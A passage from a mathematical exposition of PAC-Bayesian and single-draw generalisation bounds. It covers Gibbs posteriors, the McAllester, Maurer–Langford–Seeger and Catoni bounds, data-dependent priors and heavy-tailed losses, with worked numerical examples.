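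The left side is never negative, and it is zero only when $P=Q_h$. So $\mathbb{E}_P[h]-D(P\|Q)$ is at most $\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^h]$, with equality at $P=Q_h$.

For example, suppose $h$ equals 10 on a set of hypotheses with prior probability 0.001 and 0 everywhere else. If $P$ is the prior restricted to that set, the average of $h$ is 10 and the relative entropy is $\log 1000\approx 6.91$, so the difference is 3.09. The left side of the formula is 3.14, which the best $P$ attains by putting about 4% of its mass outside the set.

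Now let the function depend on the training set too, and call it $f(w,Z)$. For every training set and every $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P}[f(W,Z)]\le D(P\|Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\bigl[e^{f(W,Z)}\bigr].$$

This holds with certainty. The last term depends on the training set, but $P$ does not appear in it. One application of Markov's inequality to that term gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set,

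$$\text{for all }P:\quad \mathbb{E}_{W\sim P}[f(W,Z)]\le D(P\|Q)+\log\frac{\xi}{\delta},\qquad \xi=\mathbb{E}_Z\,\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\bigl[e^{f(W,Z)}\bigr].$$

Hellström and colleagues derive their PAC-Bayesian bounds from an inequality of this form. It can fail only on training sets where $\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}[e^{f(W,Z)}]$ is unusually large. On all other training sets it holds for every posterior, including one found by a long search. This guarantee does not cover all values of $\lambda$ at once, because $f$ depends on $\lambda$ and so the training sets on which the inequality can fail differ from one value to another.

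Alquier describes PAC-Bayesian bounds as a generalisation of the union bound. With a uniform prior over $M$ hypotheses, the inequality reproduces the bound for finite classes. With a non-uniform prior, $\log(1/Q(w))$ replaces $\log M$ for a posterior that puts all its probability on hypothesis $w$. For infinite classes, where a single hypothesis usually has prior probability zero, the posterior has to be spread over a set of hypotheses. If the posterior is the prior restricted to a set $A$, its relative entropy with respect to the prior is $\log(1/Q(A))$. A relative entropy of 500, a value used in the examples below, corresponds to a set with prior probability $e^{-500}$, about $10^{-217}$.

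### The posterior that minimises the bound

For any distribution $P$ over hypotheses, write $L(P)$ and $\hat L(P,Z)$ for the averages of the population loss and the training loss under $P$. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, choosing $f(w,Z)=\lambda\,\mathrm{gen}(w,Z)-\lambda^2/(8n)$ makes $\xi\le1$ and gives the linear form of the bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $P$,

$$L(P)\le\hat L(P,Z)+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{D(P\|Q)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

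To minimise the right side over $P$, it is enough to minimise $\hat L(P,Z)+D(P\|Q)/\lambda$. That is the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}_P[-\lambda\hat L(W,Z)]-D(P\|Q)$, which is the Donsker–Varadhan problem with $h=-\lambda\hat L$. The solution is the reweighted prior

$$\hat P_\lambda(dw)=\frac{e^{-\lambda\hat L(w,Z)}\,Q(dw)}{\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\bigl[e^{-\lambda\hat L(W,Z)}\bigr]},$$

known as the **Gibbs posterior**. The name comes from statistical mechanics, where the same formula gives the distribution of a system's states at inverse temperature $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ it equals the prior, and as $\lambda$ grows it concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest training loss.

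The rarer the good hypotheses are under the prior, the larger $\lambda$ must be for the Gibbs posterior to concentrate on them. Suppose a set with prior probability $e^{-500}$ has training loss 0.02 and every other hypothesis has training loss 0.5. The set receives total weight $e^{-500-0.02\lambda}$ and the rest receive about $e^{-0.5\lambda}$. The set dominates only when $0.48\lambda>500$, or $\lambda$ is above about 1,040. Below that, the Gibbs posterior puts nearly all its mass on hypotheses that do no better than guessing.

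Alquier points out that $\lambda$ matters more here than in a bound on the population loss of the hypothesis with the lowest training loss. A bad $\lambda$ makes either bound worse, but with a Gibbs posterior it also makes the predictions worse, because the posterior depends on $\lambda$. If the bound is loose, the $\lambda$ that minimises it will probably work badly in practice.

The Gibbs posterior can be hard to sample from, so people often minimise the bound over a simpler family. For a Gaussian posterior with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ weights, and a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$,

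$$D(P\|Q)=\frac{\|m\|^2}{2\tau^2}+\frac d2\Bigl[\frac{s^2}{\tau^2}+\log\frac{\tau^2}{s^2}-1\Bigr].$$

The second term grows as the weights are specified more precisely. It is 0.32 per weight at $s=\tau/2$ and 4.1 at $s=\tau/100$. For 1,000 weights, setting $s=\tau/100$ adds 4,105 to the relative entropy, and with 10,000 examples this makes the gap term about 0.45 even if $m=0$. The bound can therefore be small only if a good deal of noise can be added to the weights without losing accuracy.

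Catoni uses the same freedom to handle a learner that returns a single hypothesis. He replaces that hypothesis with the prior restricted to all hypotheses that classify the training set in the same way as the one returned. The training loss stays the same, and no other posterior supported on those hypotheses has a smaller relative entropy to the prior. Catoni expects the change to affect few predictions on new inputs, provided the model does not overfit badly.

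### Three comparison functions

The linear form compares the two losses by subtracting one from the other. Germain, Lacasse, Laviolette and Marchand, whose result Alquier presents, allow any convex function $\Delta(q,p)$ of a training loss $q$ and a population loss $p$. Setting $f(w,Z)=n\Delta(\hat L(w,Z),L(w))$ and using Jensen's inequality to move the posterior average inside $\Delta$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $P$,

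$$\Delta\bigl(\hat L(P,Z),L(P)\bigr)\le\frac{D(P\|Q)+\log(\xi/\delta)}{n}.$$

Three choices of $\Delta$ account for most of the bounds in use. All three apply to losses between 0 and 1.

**The square-root bound.** David McAllester's bound of 1999, the first for a general class of hypotheses, was

$$L(P)\le\hat L(P,Z)+\sqrt{\frac{D(P\|Q)+\log(1/\delta)+\frac52\log n+8}{2n-1}} .$$

With the choice $\Delta(q,p)=2(p-q)^2$, later work reduced this to

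$$L(P)\le\hat L(P,Z)+\sqrt{\frac{D(P\|Q)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

It is almost the same as the corrected bound of Hellström and Durisi with $\sigma=1/2$.

**The Maurer–Langford–Seeger (MLS) bound.** Here $\Delta$ is the binary relative entropy, that is, the relative entropy between two biased coins with probabilities $q$ and $p$ of landing heads:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

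John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the original version. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, tightened it to

$$\mathrm{kl}\bigl(\hat L(P,Z)\,\|\,L(P)\bigr)\le\frac{D(P\|Q)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}\qquad(n\ge8).$$

The work lies in showing that $\xi\le2\sqrt n$. Maurer first uses convexity to show that, among losses with a given mean, those taking only the values 0 and 1 make $\xi$ largest. For such losses the number of errors $k$ is binomial, and its probability contains the factor $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. The exponential of $n\,\mathrm{kl}(k/n\|p)$ contains the reciprocal of the same factor. The two cancel, so the unknown population loss disappears:

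$$\mathbb{E}_Z\Bigl[e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(w,Z)\|L(w))}\Bigr]=\sum_{k=0}^n\binom nk\Bigl(\frac kn\Bigr)^k\Bigl(1-\frac kn\Bigr)^{n-k}.$$

By Stirling's formula, the sum is close to $\sqrt{\pi n/2}$. For $n=10{,}000$ it is at most about 127, below the stated limit of 200.

Maurer also proves that the sum is at least $\sqrt n$, so any proof that removes the $\sqrt n$ from the bound would need a completely different approach. Other authors have removed it by multiplying the relative entropy by a constant above 1. This loosens the bound overall whenever the relative entropy grows faster than $\log n$, which Maurer calls the generic case in machine learning.

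The divisor in the MLS bound is $n$. Hellström and colleagues print $2n$, both here and in their version for data-dependent priors, but this must be a slip because the bound with $2n$ is false. A counterexample is a single hypothesis fixed in advance, for which the relative entropy is zero, with population loss 0.00065, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.001$. This hypothesis makes no training errors with probability 0.0015. When that happens, the version with $2n$ gives an upper bound of 0.00061 on the population loss, which is too low. The bound therefore fails with probability at least 0.0015, which exceeds $\delta$.

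**Catoni's bound.** Catoni fixes a number $a>0$ in advance and uses

$$\Delta_a(q,p)=-\log\bigl(1-p\,(1-e^{-a})\bigr)-aq .$$

For the 0–1 loss this makes $\xi$ exactly 1, because the first term is the logarithm of the very average that the exponential of the training loss produces. (It is $\beta$ times the surrogate $M_\beta$ from Zhang's inequality, with $\beta=a$.) Solving for the population loss gives

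$$L(P)\le\frac{1-\exp\Bigl(-a\hat L(P,Z)-\frac{D(P\|Q)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Bigr)}{1-e^{-a}} .$$

This bound has no $\sqrt n$ term, but the choice of $a$ may turn out to be poor.

For fixed $q$ and $p$, the largest value of $\Delta_a(q,p)$ over all $a$ is $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$. The MLS bound is therefore what Catoni's bound would be if one could choose $a$ after seeing the data, except that $\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ replaces $\log(1/\delta)$. For $n=10{,}000$, being able to choose $a$ afterwards adds about 5.3 to the numerator.

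For each fixed $a$, the Gibbs posterior with $\lambda=an$ minimises Catoni's bound. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) use the connection to show that a Gibbs posterior also minimises the MLS bound, which had seemed to have no closed-form minimiser. Alquier reports that, on average over training sets, no other choice of $\Delta$ seems able to improve on the MLS bound by more than its $\log(2\sqrt n)$ term.

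### Why small training losses help

The square-root bound adds the same amount whatever the training loss is. It follows from the MLS bound through Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge2(p-q)^2$, which is close to an equality only when both losses are near 1/2. In that case, errors on the training set behave like fair coin flips, and the training loss of a fixed hypothesis on 10,000 examples has a standard deviation of 0.005. For a hypothesis with population loss 0.02, the standard deviation is only 0.0014. A training loss far below the population loss is then much less likely, and the binary relative entropy accounts for this.

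Take $n=10{,}000$, a relative entropy of 500, $\delta=0.05$ and a training loss of 0.02. The numerator of the MLS bound is $500+\log 4000\approx508.3$, so the binary relative entropy is at most 0.0508. The square-root form gives

$$0.02+\sqrt{0.0508/2}\approx0.179 .$$

(McAllester's original constants give 0.183.) The binary form requires the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(0.02\|p)\le0.0508$. No formula gives this $p$, but a computer finds it immediately by bisection. It is 0.0995, a little over half the other figure.

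If $b$ denotes the right side of the MLS bound and the training loss is zero, the population loss is at most $1-e^{-b}$, because $\mathrm{kl}(0\|p)=-\log(1-p)$. This is less than $b$, so the bound falls like $1/n$ if the relative entropy stays the same. With the relative entropy held at 500, increasing $n$ from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers the bound from 0.050 to 0.0051, while the square-root form falls only from 0.159 to 0.050. In practice, more data tend to move the posterior further from the prior, which increases the relative entropy and makes the improvement smaller.

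For training losses above zero, the inequality $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge(p-q)^2/(2p)$, valid for $p>q$, leads to the explicit form

$$L(P)\le\hat L(P,Z)+\sqrt{2\hat L(P,Z)\,b}+2b ,$$

which Alquier credits to Tolstikhin and Seldin (but prints with $2n$ where $n$ belongs). The slow term, of order $\sqrt{1/n}$, has the training loss as a factor under the root. When the training loss is about as small as $b$ or smaller, the term of order $1/n$ determines the bound.

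Catoni's bound reaches the same rate in another way. Since $1-e^{-x}\le x$, it is at most

$$\frac{a}{1-e^{-a}}\,\hat L(P,Z)+\frac{D(P\|Q)+\log(1/\delta)}{n(1-e^{-a})} .$$

When the relative entropy is constant, the best $\lambda$ in the linear form grows like $\sqrt n$. Keeping $a$ fixed instead makes $\lambda=an$ grow in proportion to $n$, so the second term is of order $1/n$, but the training loss is multiplied by a factor above 1. This factor hardly matters when the training loss is near zero but matters a lot when it is 0.3.

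Thiemann, Igel, Wintenberger and Seldin found a form that is easier to minimise by computer. From the same inequality for $\mathrm{kl}$, for all $t$ between 0 and 2,

$$L(P)\le\frac{\hat L(P,Z)}{1-t/2}+\frac{b}{t(1-t/2)} .$$

Unlike $\lambda$ in the linear form, $t$ may depend on the data, because these inequalities all follow from the MLS bound and so hold simultaneously whenever it holds. One can alternate between finding the best posterior for the current $t$, which is the Gibbs posterior with $\lambda=tn$, and finding the best $t$ for the current posterior.

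The table gives bounds on the population loss for four training losses, again with $n=10{,}000$, a relative entropy of 500 and $\delta=0.05$. Catoni's bound uses $a=1.68$, the best value for a training loss of 0.02.

| Bound | Training loss 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 0.159 | 0.179 | 0.259 | 0.459 |
| MLS, solved numerically | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.221 | 0.456 |
| Thiemann and colleagues, best t | 0.102 | 0.139 | 0.264 | 0.533 |
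| Catoni, a = 1.68 | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.241 | 0.523 |

At a training loss of 0.3, the MLS bound is hardly better than the square-root bound. At a training loss of 0.02, a well-chosen $a$ gives a bound only 0.0006 lower than the MLS bound. A moderately wrong $a$ is not much worse, with $a=1$ giving 0.107 and $a=3$ giving 0.110. A very small $a$ gives a much looser bound, 0.292 for $a=0.2$. The form of Thiemann and colleagues is always looser than the numerical solution because it is a relaxation of the same bound. It makes sense to use this form to find the posterior and then evaluate the MLS bound for that posterior.

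### Priors built on held-out data

In these examples, almost all of the numerator is relative entropy. The prior has to spread its mass over hypotheses that turn out to be useless, because nobody knows beforehand which ones will fit. A prior chosen using some relevant data can make the relative entropy much smaller.

The simplest way to get one is to split the training set. The learner uses $n-m$ examples to construct a prior $Q$, for instance a Gaussian centred on weights trained on those examples. The training loss in the bound then averages over the other $m$ examples only. Given the first part, $Q$ is a fixed distribution, independent of the second part, so the MLS bound applies with $m$ in place of $n$:

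$$\mathrm{kl}\bigl(\hat L_m(P)\,\|\,L(P)\bigr)\le\frac{D(P\|Q)+\log(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{m},$$

where $\hat L_m$ is the average loss on the $m$ examples. The posterior may still use all $n$ examples. This is another benefit of having a bound for all posteriors at once, since a posterior computed from both parts is one of them.

Hellström and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. Using more of the data to choose the prior can bring it closer to the posterior and so reduce the relative entropy, but it also reduces the divisor. In the running example, suppose half of the data are used to choose the prior and the loss on the other half is again 0.02. The split lowers the bound if the relative entropy drops from 500 to below about 246. If it drops to 50, the bound falls from 0.0995 to 0.049.

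One can go further and set the posterior equal to the prior. The relative entropy is then zero, and the $m$ examples serve as an ordinary test set. If a prior trained on 5,000 examples had a loss of 0.02 on the other 5,000, an exact binary-entropy test bound would give an upper limit of about 0.025, half of the 0.049 above. Using all the data for the posterior is worthwhile only if the extra examples improve the predictor, and the improvement must be large to lower the certified loss.

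A prior can also use the whole training set if it depends on each example only weakly. Alquier states a result of Dziugaite and Roy that requires the prior to be $\eta$-differentially private, meaning that replacing one example multiplies the probability of any event under the procedure that picks the prior by at most $e^\eta$. The right side of the MLS bound then grows by $\eta^2/2+\eta\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)/(2n)}$, and $4\sqrt n$ replaces $2\sqrt n$. With $\eta=0.1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the extra terms come to about 0.0065. With much weaker privacy, at $\eta=0.5$, they come to 0.13, more than twice the 0.0508 of the running example.

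Catoni's "localisation" uses no data to construct the prior, which is proportional to $e^{-\beta L(w)}Q(dw)$ and so favours hypotheses with a low population loss. Nobody can compute this prior, but it doesn't depend on the training set, so the theorem allows it, and Catoni bounds the relative entropy to it by computable quantities. According to Alquier, the method removes some $\log n$ factors from the theoretical rates, but it requires calibrating two parameters, and Alquier knew of no application to neural networks. In the random-subset setting, the prior may depend on all $2n$ examples as long as it doesn't depend on which of them the learner used.

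### Unbounded losses

Squared error and cross-entropy, the standard losses for regression and for training classifiers, have no upper limit. The general inequality requires a finite $\xi$, but the mean of $e^{\lambda|\mathrm{gen}(w,Z)|}$ can be infinite for every $\lambda>0$ if a loss occasionally takes enormous values.

Alquier and Guedj, whose 2018 theorem Hellström and colleagues reproduce, replace the exponential by a power. Choose $p>1$ and let $q=p/(p-1)$. The posterior-averaged absolute gap equals the prior average of $|\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)|$ times the density ratio $dP/dQ$. Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, separates the two factors, and Markov's inequality controls the one with the gap. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $P$,

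$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]\bigr|\le\Bigl(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\mathbb{E}_Z|\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)|^q}{\delta}\Bigr)^{1/q}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\Bigl[\Bigl(\frac{dP}{dQ}(W)\Bigr)^p\Bigr]\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

The theorem requires only a finite $q$-th moment and allows the examples to depend on one another. For independent examples whose loss has variance at most $s^2$, setting $p=q=2$ makes the first factor $s/\sqrt{n\delta}$, so the bound grows like $1/\sqrt\delta$. For $s=1/2$ and $n=10{,}000$, lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the first factor from 0.022 to 0.22. The exponent of $1/\delta$ in the formula given by Hellström and colleagues is $1/q$, although they call the dependence linear.

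The second factor is a bigger obstacle. By Jensen's inequality it is at least $e^{D(P\|Q)/q}$, so the bound contains at least $(e^{D(P\|Q)}/\delta)^{1/q}$, whereas the earlier bounds contain a root of $D(P\|Q)+\log(1/\delta)$. With $q=2$ and a relative entropy of 500, the second factor is at least $e^{250}$, which no realistic number of examples can offset. The theorem is useful for posteriors very close to their priors, or for losses with many finite moments.

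No bound on the absolute gap that assumes only a finite second moment can have a logarithm in place of $1/\sqrt\delta$. A counterexample is a single fixed hypothesis whose loss is a large value $A$ with probability $2\delta/n$ and zero otherwise. With probability almost $2\delta$, the training set contains an example with loss $A$, which makes the training loss at least $A/n$. If the mean squared loss is $M$, then $A/n=\sqrt{M/(2n\delta)}$, while the population loss is only $2\delta$ times as large. The absolute gap is therefore at least $(1-2\delta)\sqrt{M/(2n\delta)}$ with probability greater than $\delta$.

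But in this example the training loss is too high, which does no harm to a guarantee on the population loss. The harmful case is a training loss that is too low, and a non-negative loss cannot fall below zero. For $x\ge0$ we have $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$. Applying this to each example with $x=\lambda\ell(w,Z_i)/n$ gives, for every $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\bigl[e^{\lambda\,\mathrm{gen}(w,Z)}\bigr]\le e^{\lambda^2M_2/(2n)},$$

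where $M_2$ is an upper limit on the mean squared loss of every hypothesis. The Donsker–Varadhan argument then runs as before. For a fixed $\lambda$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $P$,

$$L(P)\le\hat L(P,Z)+\frac{\lambda M_2}{2n}+\frac{D(P\|Q)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda},$$

the same as for a sub-Gaussian loss with $\sigma^2=M_2$. Both the relative entropy and $\log(1/\delta)$ are back in their usual places, although the loss may have a heavy upper tail.

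If even the second moment is infinite, the inequality $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^p$, for $1<p\le2$, still works. With $M_p$ as an upper limit on the $p$-th moment of the loss, and the best fixed $\lambda$, the gap term for a given relative entropy is of order

$$M_p^{1/p}\Bigl(\frac{D(P\|Q)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Bigr)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

With heavier tails, the bound decreases more slowly as $n$ grows, but its dependence on $\delta$ stays logarithmic. Calculating the bound requires knowing the moment $M_p$, which cannot be determined from the training set alone because the rare, huge losses it depends on may be missing from the sample.

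Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues review earlier bounds for unbounded losses and find that most have at least one of four defects: a dependence on a power of $1/\delta$, a term that often does not shrink as $n$ grows, a slower rate than McAllester's when the loss is bounded, or a parameter that must be fixed before seeing the data. They prove bounds without these defects when the loss has a bounded cumulant generating function (the logarithm of the mean of $e^{\lambda(L-\ell)}$), a bounded moment, or a bounded variance. All of these bounds depend on $\delta$ through $\log(1/\delta)$, and one can optimise any remaining parameter after seeing the data.

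The exponent $(p-1)/p$ also appears in two papers from October 2026 outside the PAC-Bayesian setting. *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* bounds the population loss uniformly over a countable class of non-negative losses with a bounded $p$-th moment. Its confidence term is proportional to $(\log(1/\delta))^{(p-1)/p}$, even when the variance is infinite, and the Rademacher complexity of the class, a measure of its richness, replaces the relative entropy. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* gives an expectation bound that decreases as $n^{-(p-1)/p}$ for $p$ between 1 and 2. At $p=1.5$ and $n=10{,}000$, that factor is 0.046, compared with 0.01 when the variance is finite. If only the mean is assumed to be finite, no negative power of $n$ is a valid rate for every distribution.

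A different assumption suits models whose loss is bounded for each hypothesis separately but has no common limit, such as linear predictors with arbitrarily large weights. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, treat losses that change by at most $\kappa$ times the change in the prediction. If the predictions of hypothesis $w$ never exceed $a_w$ in size, Hoeffding's inequality gives

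$$\log\xi\le\log\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\Bigl[\exp\Bigl(\frac{\lambda^2\kappa^2a_W^2}{2n}\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

for $f=\lambda\,\mathrm{gen}$. The bound keeps its $\log(1/\delta)$, and hypotheses with huge predictions are acceptable as long as the prior makes them rare enough. For a linear predictor with inputs of length at most $B$ and a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\tau$ in each weight, the average on the right is finite only if $\lambda<\sqrt n/(\kappa B\tau)$. So $\lambda$ can grow no faster than $\sqrt n$, and this route cannot give the $1/n$ rate that bounded losses allow when the training loss is small.

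## Single-draw bounds for one dataset and one hypothesis

A PAC-Bayesian bound gives little assurance about any single network drawn from the posterior. If the posterior-averaged loss is 0.01, one draw in a hundred may have loss 1 while the others have loss 0.

### Why Markov's inequality is not enough

Markov's inequality turns the average into a statement about one draw, but it multiplies the average by $1/\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, an average of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.2 for 95% of draws. In the example used for the PAC-Bayesian bounds, with $n=10{,}000$, a relative entropy of 500 and a training loss of 0.02, the Maurer–Langford–Seeger (MLS) bound on the average loss was 0.0995. Dividing it by 0.05 gives about 2, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1.

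Using the training loss of the drawn hypothesis helps only slightly. The right side of the MLS bound also limits the posterior average of $\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(W,Z)\|L(W))$, which is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies to it. If we split a total failure probability of 0.05 equally between the dataset and the draw, we get

$$\mathrm{kl}\bigl(\hat L(W,Z)\,\|\,L(W)\bigr)\le\frac{D(P(W|Z)\|Q)+\log(2\sqrt n/0.025)}{0.025\,n}\approx2.04 ,$$

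and the population loss is at most 0.89. The factor of 40 multiplies everything in the numerator, including the relative entropy of 500. A bound derived for the single draw from the start adds a logarithm of $1/\delta$ instead, and for a typical draw it can be as low as 0.0995.

### The log ratio in place of the relative entropy

Catoni proved such a bound in 2007 for the 0–1 loss. For a fixed $a>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and the draw,

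$$L(W)\le\frac{1-\exp\Bigl(-a\hat L(W,Z)-\frac{\imath_Q(W,Z)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Bigr)}{1-e^{-a}} .$$

This is Catoni's PAC-Bayesian bound with the training loss of the drawn hypothesis in place of the average training loss, and the log ratio $\imath_Q(W,Z)=\log\frac{dP(W|Z)}{dQ}(W)$ in place of the relative entropy. Averaging the log ratio over the posterior gives the relative entropy, and Catoni called the log ratio a "disintegrated version" of it.

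Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, gave the general form. Choose any function $f(w,z)$ of hypothesis and dataset, and let $\xi=\mathbb{E}_Z\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}[e^{f(W,Z)}]$. Then, for any learning rule $P(W|Z)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and the draw,

$$f(W,Z)\le\imath_Q(W,Z)+\log\frac\xi\delta .$$

Because the proof doesn't average over the posterior, the comparison of the two losses need not be convex, as it must be in the general PAC-Bayesian bound. With $f=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(w,Z)\|L(w))$ and Maurer's result that $\xi\le2\sqrt n$, the theorem gives a single-draw MLS bound:

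$$\mathrm{kl}\bigl(\hat L(W,Z)\,\|\,L(W)\bigr)\le\frac{\imath_Q(W,Z)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues find that almost every PAC-Bayesian bound in their 2024 work has a single-draw version of this kind.

The theorem also allows a prior $Q_Z$ that depends on the training set. Rivasplata and colleagues point out that the usual assumptions (a prior chosen without the data, a bounded loss, independent examples) are used only to control $\xi$. With a data-dependent prior, one can no longer swap the order of the two averages in $\xi$, so one must bound it with a different argument.

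They supply one for the Gibbs prior $Q_Z(dw)\propto e^{-\gamma\hat L(w,Z)}Q(dw)$, based on the fact that replacing one example changes this distribution only slightly. A learner that draws from $Q_Z$ itself has a log ratio of zero at every draw. For a loss between 0 and 1, the theorem then gives

$$\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)\le\frac1{\sqrt n}\Bigl(2+\frac{4\gamma}{\sqrt n}+\log\frac{1+\sqrt e}{\delta}\Bigr).$$

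For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.10 at $\gamma=100$ and 0.46 at $\gamma=1{,}000$. The bound doesn't depend on how rare the good hypotheses are under $Q$. But if they are rare, the learner needs a large $\gamma$ to find them, which makes the bound loose.

### One learning rule

Like every single-draw bound of this kind, the theorem covers one learning rule at a time. But the rule may include a long search for the posterior with the smallest bound, provided that the whole procedure is fixed before anyone sees the data. Rivasplata and colleagues note that one rule can describe a whole parametric family, such as Gaussians whose parameters the learner computes from the data. They prefer this formulation because it makes the posterior's dependence on the data explicit.

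The bound must be loosened if the choice of network depends on the outcome of the draw. For example, someone who draws 100 networks and keeps the one with the best bound must apply the theorem to each with failure probability $\delta/100$, which adds $\log100\approx4.6$ to the numerator.

A single-draw guarantee for all posteriors at once is also possible if we give the dataset and the draw separate failure probabilities, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. With probability at least $1-\delta_1$, the training set satisfies $\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}[e^{f(W,Z)}]\le\xi/\delta_1$, a condition that doesn't involve the posterior. On such a training set, a change of measure and a second use of Markov's inequality show that, for every $P$, at least a fraction $1-\delta_2$ of the draws from $P$ satisfy

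$$f(W,Z)\le\log\frac{dP}{dQ}(W)+\log\frac{\xi}{\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

With $\delta_1=\delta_2=0.025$, the confidence term is 7.4, compared with 3.0 for a fixed rule and a joint $\delta$ of 0.05.

### Computing the ratio

Evaluating a single-draw bound requires the training loss of one hypothesis and two densities at one point. The PAC-Bayesian bound requires the average training loss over the posterior, which has no closed formula for neural networks. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) estimate this average by sampling networks and add a second bound for the sampling error. If 100 sampled networks have an average training loss of 0.02, their formula gives an upper bound of 0.09 on the posterior average at $\delta=0.05$. With 10,000 networks and the same average loss, the upper bound falls to 0.024.

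But the densities must be known, and nobody can write down the density of the weights that stochastic gradient descent produces. The usual solution is to add Gaussian noise of known variance to the trained weights and treat the noisy network as the draw.

The ratio also exists only if the posterior is absolutely continuous with respect to the prior. Hellström and Durisi's corrected bounds require absolute continuity in both directions, to avoid measurability problems. The ratio is then positive as well as finite, except on events of probability zero.

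Alquier proves a single-draw bound for bounded losses assuming only the first direction, since the change of measure can ignore hypotheses that the learner never returns. The bound therefore covers a posterior that is the prior restricted to a set $A$, which satisfies only the first direction. The log ratio for this posterior is $\log(1/Q(A))$ at every draw, so it equals the relative entropy.

### Negative values

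The relative entropy is never negative, but the log ratio is negative whenever the drawn hypothesis has a higher density under the prior than under the posterior. If the log ratio is negative enough, the term under the root in a square-root bound can also be negative. Hellström and Durisi note that this happens with probability at most $\delta$. The mean of $e^{-\imath_Q(W,Z)}$ is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the log ratio falls below $-t$ with probability at most $e^{-t}$. In their corrected bound, where the term under the root is $\imath_Q(W,Z)+\log(\sqrt n/\delta)$, the probability that it is negative is at most $\delta/\sqrt n$, or 0.0005 for $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$.

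When the quantity under the root is negative, the bound on the squared gap fails, because a square cannot be negative. The failure probability $\delta$ already covers these draws, so it does not need to be increased.

The Gibbs posterior shows what negative values do. Its log ratio is $-\lambda\hat L(w,Z)-\log\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}[e^{-\lambda\hat L(W,Z)}]$, so for every $w$

$$\hat L(w,Z)+\frac{\imath_Q(w,Z)}{\lambda}=-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\bigl[e^{-\lambda\hat L(W,Z)}\bigr].$$

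The right side doesn't depend on $w$, because a draw with a higher training loss has a lower log ratio and the two differences cancel. Catoni observes that the single-draw and PAC-Bayesian bounds therefore have the same value for this posterior.

In the earlier example, a set of hypotheses has prior probability $e^{-500}$ and training loss 0.02, and all other hypotheses have training loss 0.5. At $\lambda=2{,}000$, a draw from the good set has a log ratio of 500, so the training loss plus the log ratio divided by $\lambda$ is $0.02+0.25=0.27$. A draw from outside the set has a log ratio of $-460$, so the sum is $0.5-0.23=0.27$. With the remaining terms for $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.30 in both cases. The bound is presumably false for the second draw, because its training loss is 0.5, but such a draw has a probability of about $e^{-460}$.

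### Gaussian posteriors

For most other posteriors the bound varies from draw to draw. Gaussians with equal variances show by how much. Let the posterior have mean $m$, the prior have mean $v$, and both have standard deviation $s$ in each weight. The learner draws $W=m+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the Gaussian noise. The normalising constants of the two densities cancel, leaving

$$\imath_Q(W,Z)=\frac{\|m+\varepsilon-v\|^2-\|\varepsilon\|^2}{2s^2}=\frac{\|m-v\|^2}{2s^2}+\frac{\varepsilon\cdot(m-v)}{s^2}.$$

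The first term on the right is the relative entropy, which we write as $D$. The second is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, with mean zero and variance $\|m-v\|^2/s^2=2D$. The log ratio at a draw is therefore Gaussian with mean $D$ and variance $2D$, whatever the number of weights.

For $D=1{,}000$ the standard deviation of the log ratio is about 45, or 4.5% of the mean. The table shows how this variation affects the MLS bounds for $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and a training loss of 0.02. The last column is for an unlucky draw, whose log ratio is two standard deviations above the mean.

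| D | Standard deviation of log ratio | Chance of a negative log ratio | PAC-Bayesian bound | Single-draw bound, unlucky draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 24% | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.3% | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 14 | below 10⁻¹¹ | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 45 | negligible | 0.152 | 0.160 |

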